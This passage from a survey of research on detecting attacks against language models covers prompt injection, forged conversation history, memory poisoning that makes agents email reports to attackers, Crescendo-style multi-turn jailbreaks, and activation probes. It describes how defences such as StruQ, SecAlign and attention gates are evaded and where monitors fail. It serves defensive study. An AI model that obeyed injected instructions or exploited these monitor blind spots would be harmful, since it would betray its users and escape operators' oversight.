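The strictest content-free detectors compare records of a conversation without interpreting its text. Giovanny and colleagues built a set of such checks to accompany their coverage theorem. In *Detectable Epistemic Attack Layers*, they tested these checks and several older defences on 3,249 conversations.

### How a history check works

A history check confirms that the conversation an application is about to send to the model is still the one it stored:

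1. After each reply, the software writes all the turns and their roles as one string. The format has to be fixed, because even an extra space would change the hash.
2. It computes a keyed hash of the string, which depends on a secret key as well as the text.
3. It stores the hash on the server, out of reach of the user's browser and of any program that can edit the history.
4. Before the next turn, it writes out the history and computes the hash again.
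5. If the two hashes match, the history goes to the model. If they differ, the software restores the last clean copy and logs the event.

Suppose a shop's chatbot tells a customer they have 30 days to return an item, and before the customer's next message, someone changes "30" to "300" in the stored answer. The hashes in the table are invented and much shorter than real ones.

| Moment | Stored answer | Keyed hash of the whole history |
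|---|---|---|
| After the reply | 30 days | 4f9a27 |
| Before the next turn, if nothing has changed | 30 days | 4f9a27 (match) |
| Before the next turn, if someone has altered the answer | 300 days | b71c05 (no match) |

An attacker can alter the history and compute a valid plain hash for it, the kind Giovanny and colleagues tested. Adding a key prevents this. But if the browser holds both the history and its hash, a user could still send back an earlier version of the conversation with its genuine hash, removing a turn in which the shop refused a refund. The server can prevent this by keeping the latest hash and comparing the history with it.

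### Signed changes, source checks and their cost

With signed state changes, software digitally signs each legitimate edit it makes to the history, and a verifier accepts only edits from authorised software. Another version adds every hash to a ledger whose existing entries can't be changed. Giovanny and colleagues tested both, but they simulated the secure hardware that would protect the ledger.

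The source check compares the record attached to each retrieved document or tool result with a list of expected sources. In the tests, it flagged all 60 documents with forged records and none of the 60 with genuine records. The companion search for forged role markers, which depends on content, also flagged all 60 forged cases and none of the 60 harmless ones.

The checks slowed conversations by more than the 5% limit Giovanny and colleagues had set. Across 450 pairs of turns, the median slowdown was 11.6% on Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite and 13.8% on GLM-4.5-Air. They cite much shorter delays for two other systems, a total slowdown of 2% to 4% for one that verifies stored state and under 5 milliseconds per change for one that signs edits.

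GLM took about 3.3 seconds longer per turn with the checks on than when the researchers sent the same prompts again with the checks off. Hashing takes microseconds, so it can't explain this delay. Changes in server speed, or the provider's caching of repeated prompts, may account for much of the difference.

### Eight kinds of defence under the same attacks

Each test conversation had 15 turns and covered one of ten subjects, such as basic arithmetic. At the fifth turn, the attacker introduced a false statement by altering the stored history, inventing a source or ordering the model to treat the statement as true. The tests used Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, GLM-4.5-Air and GPT-5.4 Mini, though not every experiment included all three. Another language model labelled each reply according to whether it adopted the false statement. Two human annotators agreed with these labels on 95% and 97% of a sample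 of 440 turns.

The table compares eight kinds of mechanism, including three versions of the last. The detection rates come from 60 conversations for each pairing of mechanism and attack, and the false-positive rates come from 20 harmless conversations per mechanism.

| Mechanism | Altered history detected | Direct order detected | Harmless conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hash | 100% | 0% | 0% |
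| Signed changes | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Hash with ledger | 100% | 0% | 0% |
| Delimiters around the data | 10% | 100% | 45% |
| User's request repeated after the data | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Warning to ignore instructions in the data | 10% | 100% | 35% |
| Test question with a known answer | 10% | 100% | 50% |
| Gate: refuse anything that looks like an override | Not tested | 100% | 40% |
| Gate: separate instructions from data | Not tested | 100% | 0% |
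| Gate: refuse orders from data sources | Not tested | 100% | 0% |

In a larger test, the hash check detected altered history in all 126 conversations with Gemini and all 126 with GPT-5.4 Mini. It flagged none of the 600 clean conversations. A hash changes whenever the text does, so these results mainly confirm that the software works. The clean conversations contained no edits made by the application itself, so the results provide little evidence of how often such edits would cause false alarms in a real product.

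The attack that the hash check stopped had little effect on these models even without a defence. Gemini adopted the false statement in 0.1% of turns after one kind of history change and 3.6% after another, and GLM did so in 2.5% and 5.6%. With the check, the rates were 0% and 0.4% for Gemini and 2.7% and 4.7% for GLM, so the check made no clear difference to GLM. The hash check can't detect direct orders, which succeeded far more often, with adoption rates of 94.0% for Gemini and 84.2% for GLM.

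History checks can still matter. The test statements included obvious falsehoods, such as "one plus one equals one", which a model may reject no matter who appears to have said them. In the chatbot plugins that accept histories from the browser, forged turns containing instructions made several attacks much more effective.

The older defences flagged 35% to 50% of harmless conversations because their filters match phrases such as "peer-reviewed" and "do not break character", which also occur in ordinary text. Defences such as delimiters and repeated requests normally only change the prompt and don't raise alarms, so the false-positive rates measure the filters used in this comparison more than the original defences. The rates are also imprecise, with only 20 conversations per mechanism. The 95% confidence interval for the 35% figure runs from 18% to 57%.

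### Where the gates stop working

The gate that separates instructions from data accepts instructions only from the authenticated system channel. It removes any wrapping that makes a passage look like an official order and gives the rest to the model as data. With this gate, the rate at which the models adopted the false statement under a direct order fell to 0% on Gemini and 1.2% on GLM. The version that refuses orders from data sources did about as well, at 0% and 0.9%. Neither gate flagged any harmless conversations, even those containing words typical of orders, while the simple refusal gate flagged every harmless conversation with such words.

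Giovanny and colleagues then rewrote the attack without brackets or commanding language, so that it presented the false statement as an accepted fact. Gemini adopted it in 49.5% of turns with the first gate, 47.7% with the second and 48.6% with neither, so the gates gave no measurable protection. The paper describes the gates as based on provenance, but they act only when the text has the expected form, so they aren't content-free. A perfect source label wouldn't solve this problem either, because the rewritten passage gives no order and a model has to read data to use it.

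A second language model that read the suspicious passages intercepted only 46.8% of the turns containing the original order, and it flagged 4.5% of harmless turns that used similar vocabulary. The researchers didn't test it on the rewritten attack.

None of the three checks flagged any of 120 conversations with composite attacks, which spread a false claim over several harmless-looking pieces. Gemini adopted the claim in 19.5% of turns when the attack used three pieces, 30.0% with six and 34.1% with ten. GLM adopted it in 17.7% of turns with six pieces. A second type of composite attack, which used forged reasoning, also passed the checks, but neither model adopted its claim. The researchers strengthened their composite attacks partway through the study, so the adoption rates partly reflect their choice of attack.

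The researchers tested checks they had designed themselves, mostly against attacks chosen to fit the three layers in their theory. They fixed the main criteria for success in advance, which limits selective reporting but doesn't make the attacks more varied.

On ten examples from PoisonedRAG, which plants false passages in a document collection, the combined checks reduced adoption of those passages from 70% to 0%. The source check caught them because they had no source record, but it would miss a poisoned page with a valid record. On eight AgentDojo scenarios, attacks succeeded in two without a defence and in three with the hash check, but this is too few cases to show an effect.

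### Preventing injection with structured queries

A system can also give trusted source labels to the model, so that it follows instructions only from the right source. Pant and colleagues compare current models to computers that keep programs and data in the same memory and need outside enforcement to tell them apart. Databases deal with a similar problem by accepting a command and its data as separate inputs.

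In *StruQ*, Chen, Piet and colleagues (2024) applied this idea to language models with "structured queries", in which an application submits its instruction and the data separately. The software puts reserved tokens between them and deletes any imitation of those tokens from the data. The researchers also trained the model on examples whose data contained extra instructions that the correct reply ignored.

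In tests, a defense combining a filter with model training cut the success rate of one type of injection from 96% to 0% on both Llama-7B and Mistral-7B. This type uses the application's own delimiters to add a false reply and then a new instruction. The filter blocks exact copies of the delimiters, and training made the models resist close imitations, which succeeded at most 1% of the time. The quality of the models' ordinary answers hardly changed.

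The result didn't hold for every attack, even in the original paper. When the attacker had full access to the model, an automated search for an effective string of characters still succeeded 58% of the time on Llama and 56% on Mistral. The attacker's goal was only to make the model print a particular word, so these tests didn't measure how an agent with tools would behave.

In *The Attacker Moves Second*, Nasr, Carlini and colleagues (2025) later used reinforcement learning to train a language model to write injections against StruQ, and it succeeded in every case they tested. Most of its injections imitated the style of a system message. They didn't need the reserved tokens, so the filter had nothing to remove.

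SecAlign, a successor to StruQ, trains a model to prefer a reply that follows the user over one that follows the injection. The attacks in *May I have your Attention?* (2025), which require full access to the model, broke SecAlign in 75% of 40 cases on Mistral and 20% on Llama 3. Allowing the attacker five more tokens raised the Llama rate to 57.5%. In *A Critical Evaluation of Defenses against Prompt Injection Attacks* (2025), adapting an existing automated attack to StruQ and SecAlign raised its success rate by about 20 percentage points against each. Nasr and colleagues also tested Meta's larger version of SecAlign on AgentDojo. Its reported attack success rate was 2% with the standard attacks, but their adaptive search reached 96%.

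### Role embeddings and separate streams

Structured queries mark only the boundaries between messages, so the model has to infer each token's role from its surroundings. Role embeddings label every token with its role. Instructional Segment Embedding (ISE), an early method, does this by adding a learned vector for the role to the token's embedding.

*ASIDE* (Zverev, Kortukov and colleagues, 2025) instead rotates the embeddings of data tokens. It divides each embedding into pairs of numbers and turns every pair by 90 degrees, so (3, 1) becomes (−1, 3). The same word therefore has a different representation in an instruction than in data, and the attacker can't change this by typing a marker. The researchers fine-tuned the models on ordinary instructions, without examples of attacks.

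*Multi-Stream LLMs* (Su, Yang et al., 2026) goes further by giving the system, user and assistant separate streams. At each step, the model can read a token from every input stream and write one to every output stream. Each token can draw on earlier tokens in all the streams, so the streams aren't isolated from each other.

The table compares each design with an ordinary model trained on the same data. The two experiments used different models, so the table can't be used to rank the designs.

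| Design | Attack test | Ordinary model | New design |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rotated embeddings, average across models | Indirect injections from StruQ | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| Rotated embeddings, average across models | Indirect injections in text, from BIPIA | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| Separate streams, Qwen2.5-7B | Indirect injections from StruQ | 76.0% | 42.2% |
| Separate streams, Qwen3-4B | Indirect injections from StruQ | 80.7% | 41.9% |
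| Separate streams, Qwen3-4B | Attempts to extract a secret, from Gandalf | 98.8% | 95.7% |

Both designs make attacks succeed less often without training on them, but many still succeed. The benefit of separate streams almost disappeared on Gandalf, where the attacker can keep trying against the same secret. Su and colleagues used small models and little training data, so larger models trained on more data might do better.

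The evidence on ISE is mixed. Zverev and colleagues found that it gave almost no more protection than an ordinary model with delimiters, while *Semantic Overlays* (2026) reports that it outperformed the rotation method against direct injections on Qwen3. In a later test with agents, described in *Heads of Security* (2026), Shilov, Yang and colleagues applied rotation to gpt-oss-20b, and the model lost nearly all its ability to use tools. The team included three researchers who had worked on ASIDE, and it tried several ways to adapt the method.

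### Attention gates

Shilov and colleagues propose a different form of separation, in which the application labels each token as trusted, untrusted or part of the chat template. An attention head is a component of the model that sets how much weight each earlier token gets. Each head learns a multiplier between 0 and 1 for each kind of token, applies it to the weights, and rescales them to add up to 100%. Suppose a head gives equal weight to the user's request and an injected order. With multipliers of 1 and 0.1, the request gets 1/1.1, or about 91%, and the injection gets 9%. Other heads can still draw on the untrusted text, so the model can still summarise it.

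The researchers trained an attacking model to adapt its injections to each defence without access to the target's internals. The table shows the highest success rate any of their attackers reached.

| Model | No defence | SecAlign | Attention gates |
|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-20b | 97% | 85% | 10% |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 99% | 82% | 1% |

This is the strongest result for architectural separation so far, but attacks can still succeed. If an attacker could make ten independent attempts with a 10% chance each, at least one would succeed about 65% of the time. An attacker with full access to gpt-oss-20b could reach a 50% success rate against the gates with roughly three times the computation needed against the undefended model.

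The gates interfered less with ordinary tasks than SecAlign did. When a school maths question came after one solved example, Llama's accuracy was 93.7% without a defence, 93.2% with the gates and 2.0% with SecAlign. With SecAlign, Llama often answered the example instead of the question. But on AgentDyn, another set of agent tasks, the gates reduced the share of tasks that Llama completed from 33.7% to 18.3%.

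Preventing an injection can also make the model less likely to report it. When gpt-oss-20b had to summarise emails and report any injected instructions, it reported 11.0% of the injections without the gates and 3.1% with them. With only the gates that increase attention to untrusted text, it reported 28.2%. An operator who wants to know about attacks may therefore need a separate detector, even if the model ignores most attacks.

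The gates also depend on the application to supply correct labels. They normally treat the model's earlier output as trusted, so they would treat a forged assistant turn the same way unless a history check had already detected it.

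## Tests of detectors that read action logs or the shape of a conversation

When every stored record is genuine, any structural evidence of an attack is in behaviour, such as the order of an agent's tool calls or how a conversation develops over several turns. Detectors that use this evidence have reached AUROCs above 0.95 in published tests, but two of the highest scores came from comparing successful attacks with failed ones. Those two scores don't measure how well a detector tells attacks from ordinary use, which is what an operator needs.

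### Reading memory before sending

Some agents keep notes in a memory that carries over between sessions. In a memory-poisoning attack, the agent reads a document containing a hostile rule, such as sending reports to a particular outside address, and saves the rule. Days later, the user asks for a routine email, and the agent looks up the rule and sends the report to the attacker. Leong (2026), in *Retrieval Observability Bounds on Provenance Detection for Agent Memory Poisoning*, asked whether a detector could find such an attack from the names and order of the tool calls alone.

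A typical successful attack leaves this sequence in the log of the later session:

1. The agent lists the names of its stored facts. The list doesn't include the facts themselves.
2. It reads the fact that contains the attacker's address.
3. It drafts an email to that address.
4. It sends the email.

The signature is a memory read at any point before a send. An attacker can't remove it by rewording the rule, because the agent has to read memory to get the address it sends to. This assumes that every memory access is a logged call and that the address isn't available anywhere else. The second assumption can fail. In one experiment, 7 of 40 successful attacks sent the email to an attacker's address other than the one planted in that scenario.

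Leong found that in all 289 successful attacks where the assumptions held, the agent read memory before it sent an email or shared a document. The attacks covered four models and two ways of reading memory, but they came from only 87 distinct scenarios. Repeated runs of one scenario nearly always turn out the same way, so each scenario should count only once. A test then needs 35 scenarios without an exception to show that exceptions occur less than 10% of the time, and the largest single test had 33.

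The signature disappears when the application itself searches the memory and pastes the results into the prompt. The agent never calls a memory tool, so the log contains no read. With this design, attacks succeeded in 33 of 40 trials on GPT-4.1 and 20 of 40 on GPT-4o.

Leong had interpreted the missing signature in some earlier tests as the agent skipping the memory lookup because the rule was already in its prompt. A follow-up experiment ruled this out by always keeping the rule in the prompt and varying only whether the memory also contained it. Gemini 2.5 Pro read the rule from memory in all 108 trials when it was there and in none of 108 when it wasn't, and GPT-4.1 did the same. The signature had been missing in the earlier tests because the memory contained no rule to read.

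An operator can restore the missing evidence by logging the application's own memory searches, which standard monitoring formats already support. The log would show that a read took place, but not whether the agent used what it read. An agent might look up a meeting time in memory and then email an address it got elsewhere, and the sequence of calls would be the same as if the address had come from memory.

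### Harmless agents produce the same sequence

All 2,520 sessions, run with nine open-weight models, contained a planted rule, and the attack succeeded in 1,919 of them. Flagging every session with a read before a send caught 1,879 of the successful attacks and also flagged 40 of the 601 failed ones. The AUROC was 0.956, and a classifier using 19 counts and orderings of tool calls raised it to 0.990. Because every session contained an attack, these figures don't show how the detector treats harmless work. The sessions also produced only 22 distinct combinations of the 19 features, and a table listing the usual outcome for each combination did as well as the classifier.

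Leong then tested the classifier on harmless sessions. Each of 13 models had to email its team while its memory held up to five ordinary facts, such as meeting times and project deadlines. The agent had to check its memory in half of the 4,160 sessions and could choose whether to in the rest. The false-positive rate was 57.6% when checking was required and 24.7% when it was optional. The classifier flagged every session in which the agent read its memory before sending an email and no others, so these rates measure how often harmless agents checked their memory first.

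The rates behind these averages differed widely between models. Models that usually looked things up before writing, such as Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, had false-positive rates of 76% to 100%. GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 sent their emails without looking anything up and had a rate of 0%. But when GPT-4.1 could search its memory by meaning instead of looking up an exact name, it did so before writing in 33 of 40 harmless sessions. A company therefore can't rely on a false-positive rate measured with the same model but a different memory tool.

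A longer log doesn't help a detector if attacks and harmless work produce the same logs, as the total-variation limit implies. *The Oversight Gap* (2026) tested this with agent transcripts that contained no information about which of two classes they belonged to. As the transcripts grew from 2 turns to 64, accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3%, about the same as guessing.

### What an alarm is worth when attacks are rare

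Bayes' rule gives the share of alarms that are real. If a is the share of sessions that are attacks, t the true-positive rate and f the false-positive rate, then

P(attack | alarm) = t·a / (t·a + f·(1 − a)).

Suppose an operator runs 10,000 sessions, 1% of which are attacks, and the detector catches 98% of attacks. The table uses the two false-positive rates from the harmless sessions.

| False-positive rate | Attacks flagged, out of 100 | Harmless sessions flagged, out of 9,900 | Share of alarms that are real |
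|---|---|---|---|
| 24.7% | 98 | 2,445 | 3.9% |
| 57.6% | 98 | 5,702 | 1.7% |

In the better case, staff would investigate about 25 false alarms for each real attack. If only 0.1% of sessions were attacks, the shares of alarms that were real attacks would fall to 0.4% and 0.17%. Even if a detector had a false-positive rate of 1%, only about half of its alarms would be real attacks at the original 1% attack rate.

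An earlier version of Leong's paper recommended using the signature as a first filter, then checking whether the recipient was outside the organisation. This combination had separated attacks from harmless sessions perfectly, but only because every harmless email in that test went to colleagues. In a new test, agents sent 129 legitimate emails to clients, suppliers and auditors. The recipient check flagged all of them, and a check that also required an earlier memory read still flagged 58 (45%). Leong withdrew the recommendation and now describes the signature as a precondition of the attack, not evidence of malice.

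If all memory access is logged, staff could still skip any session in which the agent sent an email without first reading memory, because reading memory is a precondition of this attack. They would still need a reliable check for the remaining sessions, and Leong didn't find one.

Other features of the log were no better. In some attacks, the log doesn't record the memory search, but it does record the agent saving something to memory before it sends the email. The full classifier missed all 28 of these attacks. A version without the memory-reading features caught 24 of them but also flagged 73.7% of harmless sessions. The classifier also depended on tool names. When the attacker's goal was to share a document instead of sending an email, it caught none of 37 successful attacks until Leong set it to treat the sharing tool as equivalent to the email tool, after which it caught all 37.

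The signature also appears when the attack fails. GPT-4.1-mini and Gemini 2.5 Flash read memory before acting in all 20 of their attack trials, but wrote only to the legitimate recipient. An alarm could still be useful here, because the poisoned rule remains in memory and another model might follow it.

### Turning a conversation into a path

An attack can also develop gradually, with no single message that looks dangerous. Ozmen and Majumdar (2026), in *PSYCHOPASS*, tested whether the overall movement of a conversation reveals such attacks. Their system, PsychoPass, converts each message into an embedding with up to 4,096 dimensions, treats the sequence of embeddings as a path, and measures the path's shape.

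Two dimensions are enough to show the main measurements. Suppose three messages have the embeddings (0, 0), (3, 4) and (6, 0):

- The two steps are each 5 long, so the path length is 10.
- The first and last points are 6 apart. This is the displacement, or net drift.
- Dividing displacement by path length gives a directness of 0.6. A straight path would score 1, and one that ended where it began would score 0.

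Another measurement, circularity, is the variation in the points' distances from the centre of the path, divided by their average distance. PsychoPass also records when the largest jumps occur and how long the path keeps moving one way along a single dimension. It takes all these measurements for the user's messages, the assistant's messages and both together. Like any method that uses embeddings, it isn't strictly content-free.

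The test data came from Crescendo, a jailbreak method that starts with innocent questions and moves towards a forbidden request in small steps. One language model attacked four target models, and another judged the replies. Each attack ended when the judge rated it successful, or after eight turns. The overall success rate across 7,525 attacks was 69.6%, ranging from 48% against gpt-oss-120b to 81% against Qwen-2.5-7B.

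### The length confound

The path measurements separated successful attacks from failed ones with an AUROC of 0.991. The score was almost the same whether or not the classifier also received the number of turns. When Ozmen and Majumdar left that number out, the classifier relied instead on path length, which grows with every message.

The number of turns was so informative because the experiment always ran failed attacks for the full eight turns but stopped successful ones after an average of 3.3. Counting the turns in a finished conversation was nearly enough to tell the outcome. A live monitor couldn't use this cue, because at the third turn an attack that is about to succeed is as long as one that will fail. Length and position can also mislead probes trained on a model's activations.

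To remove the cue, Ozmen and Majumdar kept only conversations of at least six turns and cut each to six. The AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70, depending on the embedding and classifier. Embeddings based on word counts did about as well as those from a large embedding model.

The researchers then removed more turns from the end to see how early the remaining signal appeared. They compared one version of their classifier with Llama Guard 4, a Meta safety classifier that reads the text. The table shows AUROCs.

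| Turns available | Path measurements | Llama Guard 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 0.70 | 0.58 |
| 5 | 0.67 | 0.52 |
| 4 | 0.65 | 0.49 |
| 3 | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| 2 | 0.61 | 0.49 |

A weak signal was present after only two turns, before any of these attacks had succeeded. The comparison favours the path classifier, though, because it was trained to predict whether an attack would succeed. Llama Guard detects harmful text, and the early turns of a Crescendo attack contain little of it.

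Ozmen and Majumdar estimate that length accounts for 95% of the original separation. They model the scores of the two groups as bell curves of equal width whose centres are d standard deviations apart. The AUROC is then Φ(d/√2), where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below x. An AUROC of 0.991 corresponds to d = 3.35, and an AUROC of 0.70 to d = 0.74. If length and shape are independent, their squared distances add, so shape contributes 0.74²/3.35², or about 5%, and length contributes the rest.

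That estimate treats the two scores as if they came from the same conversations, but the second test left out most of the successful attacks. About 5,200 attacks succeeded in the full set, and only about 640 of those lasted at least six turns. The lower AUROC therefore applies to long successful attacks, which may differ from the much more common short ones.

A bigger gap is that the dataset contains no harmless conversations, so the AUROC doesn't measure how often the system would flag an ordinary user. A student who asks a tutor increasingly specific questions might well produce a similar path. The tests also covered only one attack method, a jailbreak in which the attacker is the user. They didn't include injected tool output or swapped roles.

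### Comparisons with harmless conversations

*Evolving and Detecting Multi-Turn Deception using Geometric Signatures* (Kumar and Cummings, 2026) did include harmless conversations and kept the length fixed at five questions. A language model wrote 60 sets whose questions each seem innocent but together seek information about building a bomb. For comparison, the researchers wrote 10 harmless sets and took 139 more from a collection of general conversations.

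Their detector uses seven measurements. Three describe the shape of the set:

- Angular coverage is high when the questions approach the forbidden topic from different directions. It is 1 minus the largest cosine similarity between any two of the directions from the topic to the questions.
- The distance ratio divides the distance from the topic to the nearest question by the distance to the farthest. Distances of 0.4 and 0.8 give a ratio of 0.5.
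- Linearity is close to 1 when the questions lie along a straight line in the embedding space.

The other four are the mean, standard deviation, minimum and maximum of the similarities between pairs of questions. A small neural network combines all seven.

On the test data, the detector caught 16 of 18 deceptive sets and flagged 4 of 45 harmless ones, a false-positive rate of 8.9%. With so few cases, the 95% confidence interval for that rate is about 3.5% to 21%. If the 8.9% rate held in use and 1% of question sets were deceptive, only about 9% of alarms would be real. Given only the first three questions of each set, the detector caught the same share of deceptive sets, but its precision, the share of alarms that are real, fell from 80% to 64%, which corresponds to nine false alarms instead of four.

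This detector depends even more directly on content than PsychoPass does, because two of its shape measurements start from an embedding of the forbidden topic. An operator would have to choose each topic in advance. All the deceptive sets also shared one subject, while most of the harmless ones came from general conversations, so the network may partly have learned to separate single-topic questions from varied ones. Harmless questions from a chemistry class would be a harder test.

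A detector that reads the full text is a benchmark for those that use structure alone. *Scalable Hierarchical Attention Transformers for Multi-Turn Jailbreak Detection in Long Conversations* (Hu, Salih and colleagues, 2026) describes a two-stage model built at Zscaler. The first stage summarises each message separately. The second looks for patterns across the summaries, such as a return to a request that the assistant had refused, and can go back to individual words. It also receives the role and position of each message, so it combines structure with wording.

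On 14,038 conversations, the detector caught 92.1% of jailbreaks with a precision of 95.9%. Its false-positive rate was half that of Claude Opus 4.7, the best of the other systems tested. When the second stage had no access to individual words, the false-positive rate rose by 2.26 percentage points, so the words contained information that the message summaries had lost.

These results can't be compared directly with those of the path detectors because the datasets differ. The precision also depends on what share of the test conversations were jailbreaks. If half were, the reported figures imply a false-positive rate of about 3.9%. At that rate, if jailbreaks made up 1% of traffic, about 19% of alarms would be real. Even a detector that reads everything may therefore raise about four false alarms for each real one.

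### Packet sizes and timing

Some methods use even less information than an action log. In the Microsoft study *Whisper Leak*, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested how much an eavesdropper can learn from encrypted traffic between a user and a chatbot. Chatbots usually send a reply in small pieces as the model produces it. Encryption hides the text of each piece but not its size or timing, and a longer word makes a larger piece.

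The researchers asked 28 models about the legality of money laundering in 100 phrasings, mixed in 11,716 unrelated questions, and trained classifiers to recognise the money-laundering questions from the traffic alone. They measured performance by the area under the precision–recall curve, where guessing would score roughly 50% on this data. The best classifier scored above 97% for 17 of the 28 models. Sizes were usually much more informative than timing. For Mistral Large, for example, the best score was 100% with sizes alone and 64% with timing alone.

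McDonald and Bar Or also considered a case where only about one conversation in 10,000 concerns the target topic. For 17 models, they projected that an eavesdropper could find at least 5% of the target conversations without any false alarms. They advise caution, and the sample is too small to confirm the projection. Even if a classifier made no errors on all 11,716 unrelated questions, its true false-positive rate could be as high as about 1 in 3,900. At that rate, if an eavesdropper found 20% of the target conversations, only about 7% of the alarms would be correct.

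The study shows that traffic records can reveal a conversation's topic even though they contain none of its text. A company that kept packet sizes instead of messages to protect its users' privacy would still hold information about what they discussed. OpenAI and Microsoft now disguise these sizes by adding random padding to each piece of a response, which reduced one classifier's score for GPT-4o-mini from 97.5% to 92.9%. A security monitor that relied on packet sizes would also lose accuracy.

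McDonald and Bar Or tested one topic, using single questions rather than multi-turn conversations, and did not test prompt injection or role reversal. An injection that changed the subject or length of a reply might affect the traffic, but no published test seems to have measured this.

### Token statistics

Bi-predictability measures how strongly successive messages in a conversation are linked. As *A Mathematical Theory of Agency and Intelligence* (2026) defines it,

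P = I(S, A; S′) / (H(S) + H(A) + H(S′)).

In a conversation, S is the context so far, A is the model's reply and S′ is the next prompt. H is entropy, or uncertainty measured in bits, and I is the number of bits that the context and reply together reveal about the next prompt. Suppose the context is a coin flip, the reply is always the same and the next prompt repeats the result of the flip. Then I is 1 bit and the entropies of S, A and S′ are 1, 0 and 1, so P is 0.5, its maximum. If the next prompt were an unrelated coin flip, P would be 0.

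In the experiment, Llama 3.1 8B talked with Claude, ChatGPT and Gemini for a total of 4,574 turns. The researchers inserted contradictions, changes of topic and irrelevant remarks at fixed points. They calculated P and a related measure from token frequencies, without interpreting the text. The two measures detected the disruption in all nine trials of each condition, but with so few trials the true detection rate could be as low as about 70%. An early paper on the method, *Bi-Predictability*, presented the 100% detection rate as evidence for a practical real-time monitor, but that rate does not account for false alarms, so a monitor that flagged every turn would also reach 100%.

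The current version of that paper, *Toward Measuring Structural Drift in LLM Communication Loops* (Hafez, Nazeri and Wei, 2026), is more cautious. Hafez and colleagues state that they don't have a validated detector and haven't measured its sensitivity or false-alarm rate. Their new measure takes the uncertainty that remains about the next message once the previous one is known, and calculates the share that the current message removes. This share fell by 87% to 92% when they replaced the real messages with others from the same conversation.

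A replaced message resembles a forged turn, but this test replaced every message on one side of the conversation, so a single forged turn would change the average much less. The measure also needs long conversations. It gave a usable reading of the model's side in only 25 of 58 conversations between a person and a chatbot, although these had 25 to 1,402 exchanges.

A second measure, closure, is more like the history checks described earlier. It tests whether the message that one part of a system produced is the one the next part received. Hafez and colleagues do this by comparing the entropies of the two sets of messages. This is weaker than comparing hashes, because the entropies can be equal even when the messages differ. Their logs contained only one copy of each message, so they couldn't test closure on a real fault.

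Statistics of this kind can also miss a serious failure. *The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (2026) tested models that had to track changing information for 100 turns. With the full history in the prompt, accuracy collapsed within about 20 turns. None of the monitors tested gave a reliable early warning across models. The conversations remained about as coherent as before, and a measure of stability improved while the answers got worse. No attacker was involved, but the same monitors might miss an attack that left a conversation just as coherent and stable.

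A result from Hafez and colleagues suggests a possible test for role reversal. They measured how much the entropy of each side's token frequencies changed from one message to the next. In 57 of the 58 conversations between a person and a chatbot, one side had the larger changes more often. In 2,171 conversations between two people, neither side did overall. If users and assistants differ in this way, swapping their roles partway through a conversation might reverse the pattern. The researchers didn't try this, and all 58 chatbot conversations came from one person, so the difference may reflect that person's writing habits.

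## Tests of detectors that read the model's internal state

The record of a conversation can be the same whether or not the model has mistaken a web page for its user, but the model's activations may still differ. Most detectors that use activations are probes, like the one Ye and colleagues trained to estimate roles.

These detectors fall between those that use only structure and those that use wording. A probe can score a message without judging whether it is true or hostile, and without anyone reading it. But every word affects the activations, so an attacker can change the score by rewording the text. Probes add little computation because the model has already done most of it.

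### An alarm for mismatched roles

Ye and colleagues built their role probes to study models and left open whether they would work as detectors. Edelman and colleagues made them into a detector by adding a fact that the serving software always has, the true role of each message. The detector works as follows:

1. The software records that a message is a tool result.
2. As the model processes the message, the probe estimates for each token whether the model treats it as tool output.
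3. The message gets the score of the token that looks least like tool output.
4. If that score passes a threshold, the detector raises an alarm, because the role in the activations doesn't match the role on record.

Suppose a web page of 200 tokens contains a forged user message of 10 tokens. If each of those 10 tokens scores 0.97 and each of the others scores 0.01, the page scores 0.97. The average over all 200 tokens would be only 0.06, and an attacker could lower it further by adding harmless text.

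Edelman and colleagues trained their probes on generated conversations with genuine role markers and a plausible order of turns, but with random tokens in every message. Each training run used 86,650 of these conversations, none of which contained an attack. Random text gives no clue about who is speaking, so a probe can succeed only by finding how the activations represent the role that the markers set. In a real attack, forged markers or a user-like style can shift the activations in the same direction, and the probe detects that shift. Ye and colleagues had used single messages of ordinary web text, and Edelman and colleagues credit the switch to whole conversations for much of the improvement.

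The tests used Gemma 4 31B and Qwen3.5-27B. The attacks ranged from imitations of a user's style to complete forged turns, and only those that had fooled the model at least once in eight attempts were included. On both models, the probes could catch more than 99% of these attacks without flagging any harmless cases. Asking the model directly who had sent a passage was unreliable under attack.

Edelman and colleagues also compared their probes, which were trained on random tokens, with three alternatives at false-positive rates below 1%. One alternative used Ye and colleagues' training method. The other two were trained on examples of injections, one with imitated content alone and the other with forged markers as well. All three caught fewer attacks than the random-token probes. Ye and colleagues' method had an advantage in this comparison, because the researchers tried more than 100 versions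 of it and kept the one that did best on this test.

The test included 2,156 harmless cases, so even with no false positives among them, the true false positive rate could be as high as about 0.14%. Only 128 of these cases came from AgentDojo, so the rate on that kind of work could be as high as about 2.3%. An operator who screens every tool result would need a larger test.

The method detects role spoofing, so it inherently misses injections that succeed without spoofing, as they did against the largest model in Fisher's test. If a model correctly identifies the source of an instruction and follows it anyway, there is no mismatch for the probe to detect.

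### Harmless text that resembles a user's message

The harmless cases in Edelman and colleagues' test were conversations with no text chosen to resemble an attack. Real tool results can contain such text, for example when a support agent opens an old chat log or a coding agent reads documentation about chat templates. In Ye and colleagues' tests, text written by users still registered as user text inside tool markers, so a role probe might well flag the chat log. The probe could then be correctly detecting that the model has confused the roles, even though no one is attacking it.

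*Are You Reading the Right Thing?* (2026) compares attacks with harmless text in the same template. Role probes on one Qwen and one Gemma model reached AUROCs of only 0.63 to 0.82 in this comparison, which shows why clean conversations alone are too easy a test. These probes followed Ye and colleagues' method and measured how strongly a passage in a user message resembled a system message, so the result doesn't show how Edelman and colleagues' probes would perform on tool results.

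### Passing the standard test without the model

Other probes learn directly from labelled injections. *Your Agentic LLMs Secretly Encode Indirect Prompt-Injection Exposure in Hidden States* (Dong, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes such probes for agents that make several tool calls. When a probe flags an injection, the system adds text to the start of the model's next piece of reasoning, because a model can still make the unsafe call even when its hidden states encode the injection. On new test data, the probes had AUROCs of 0.93 to 0.98.

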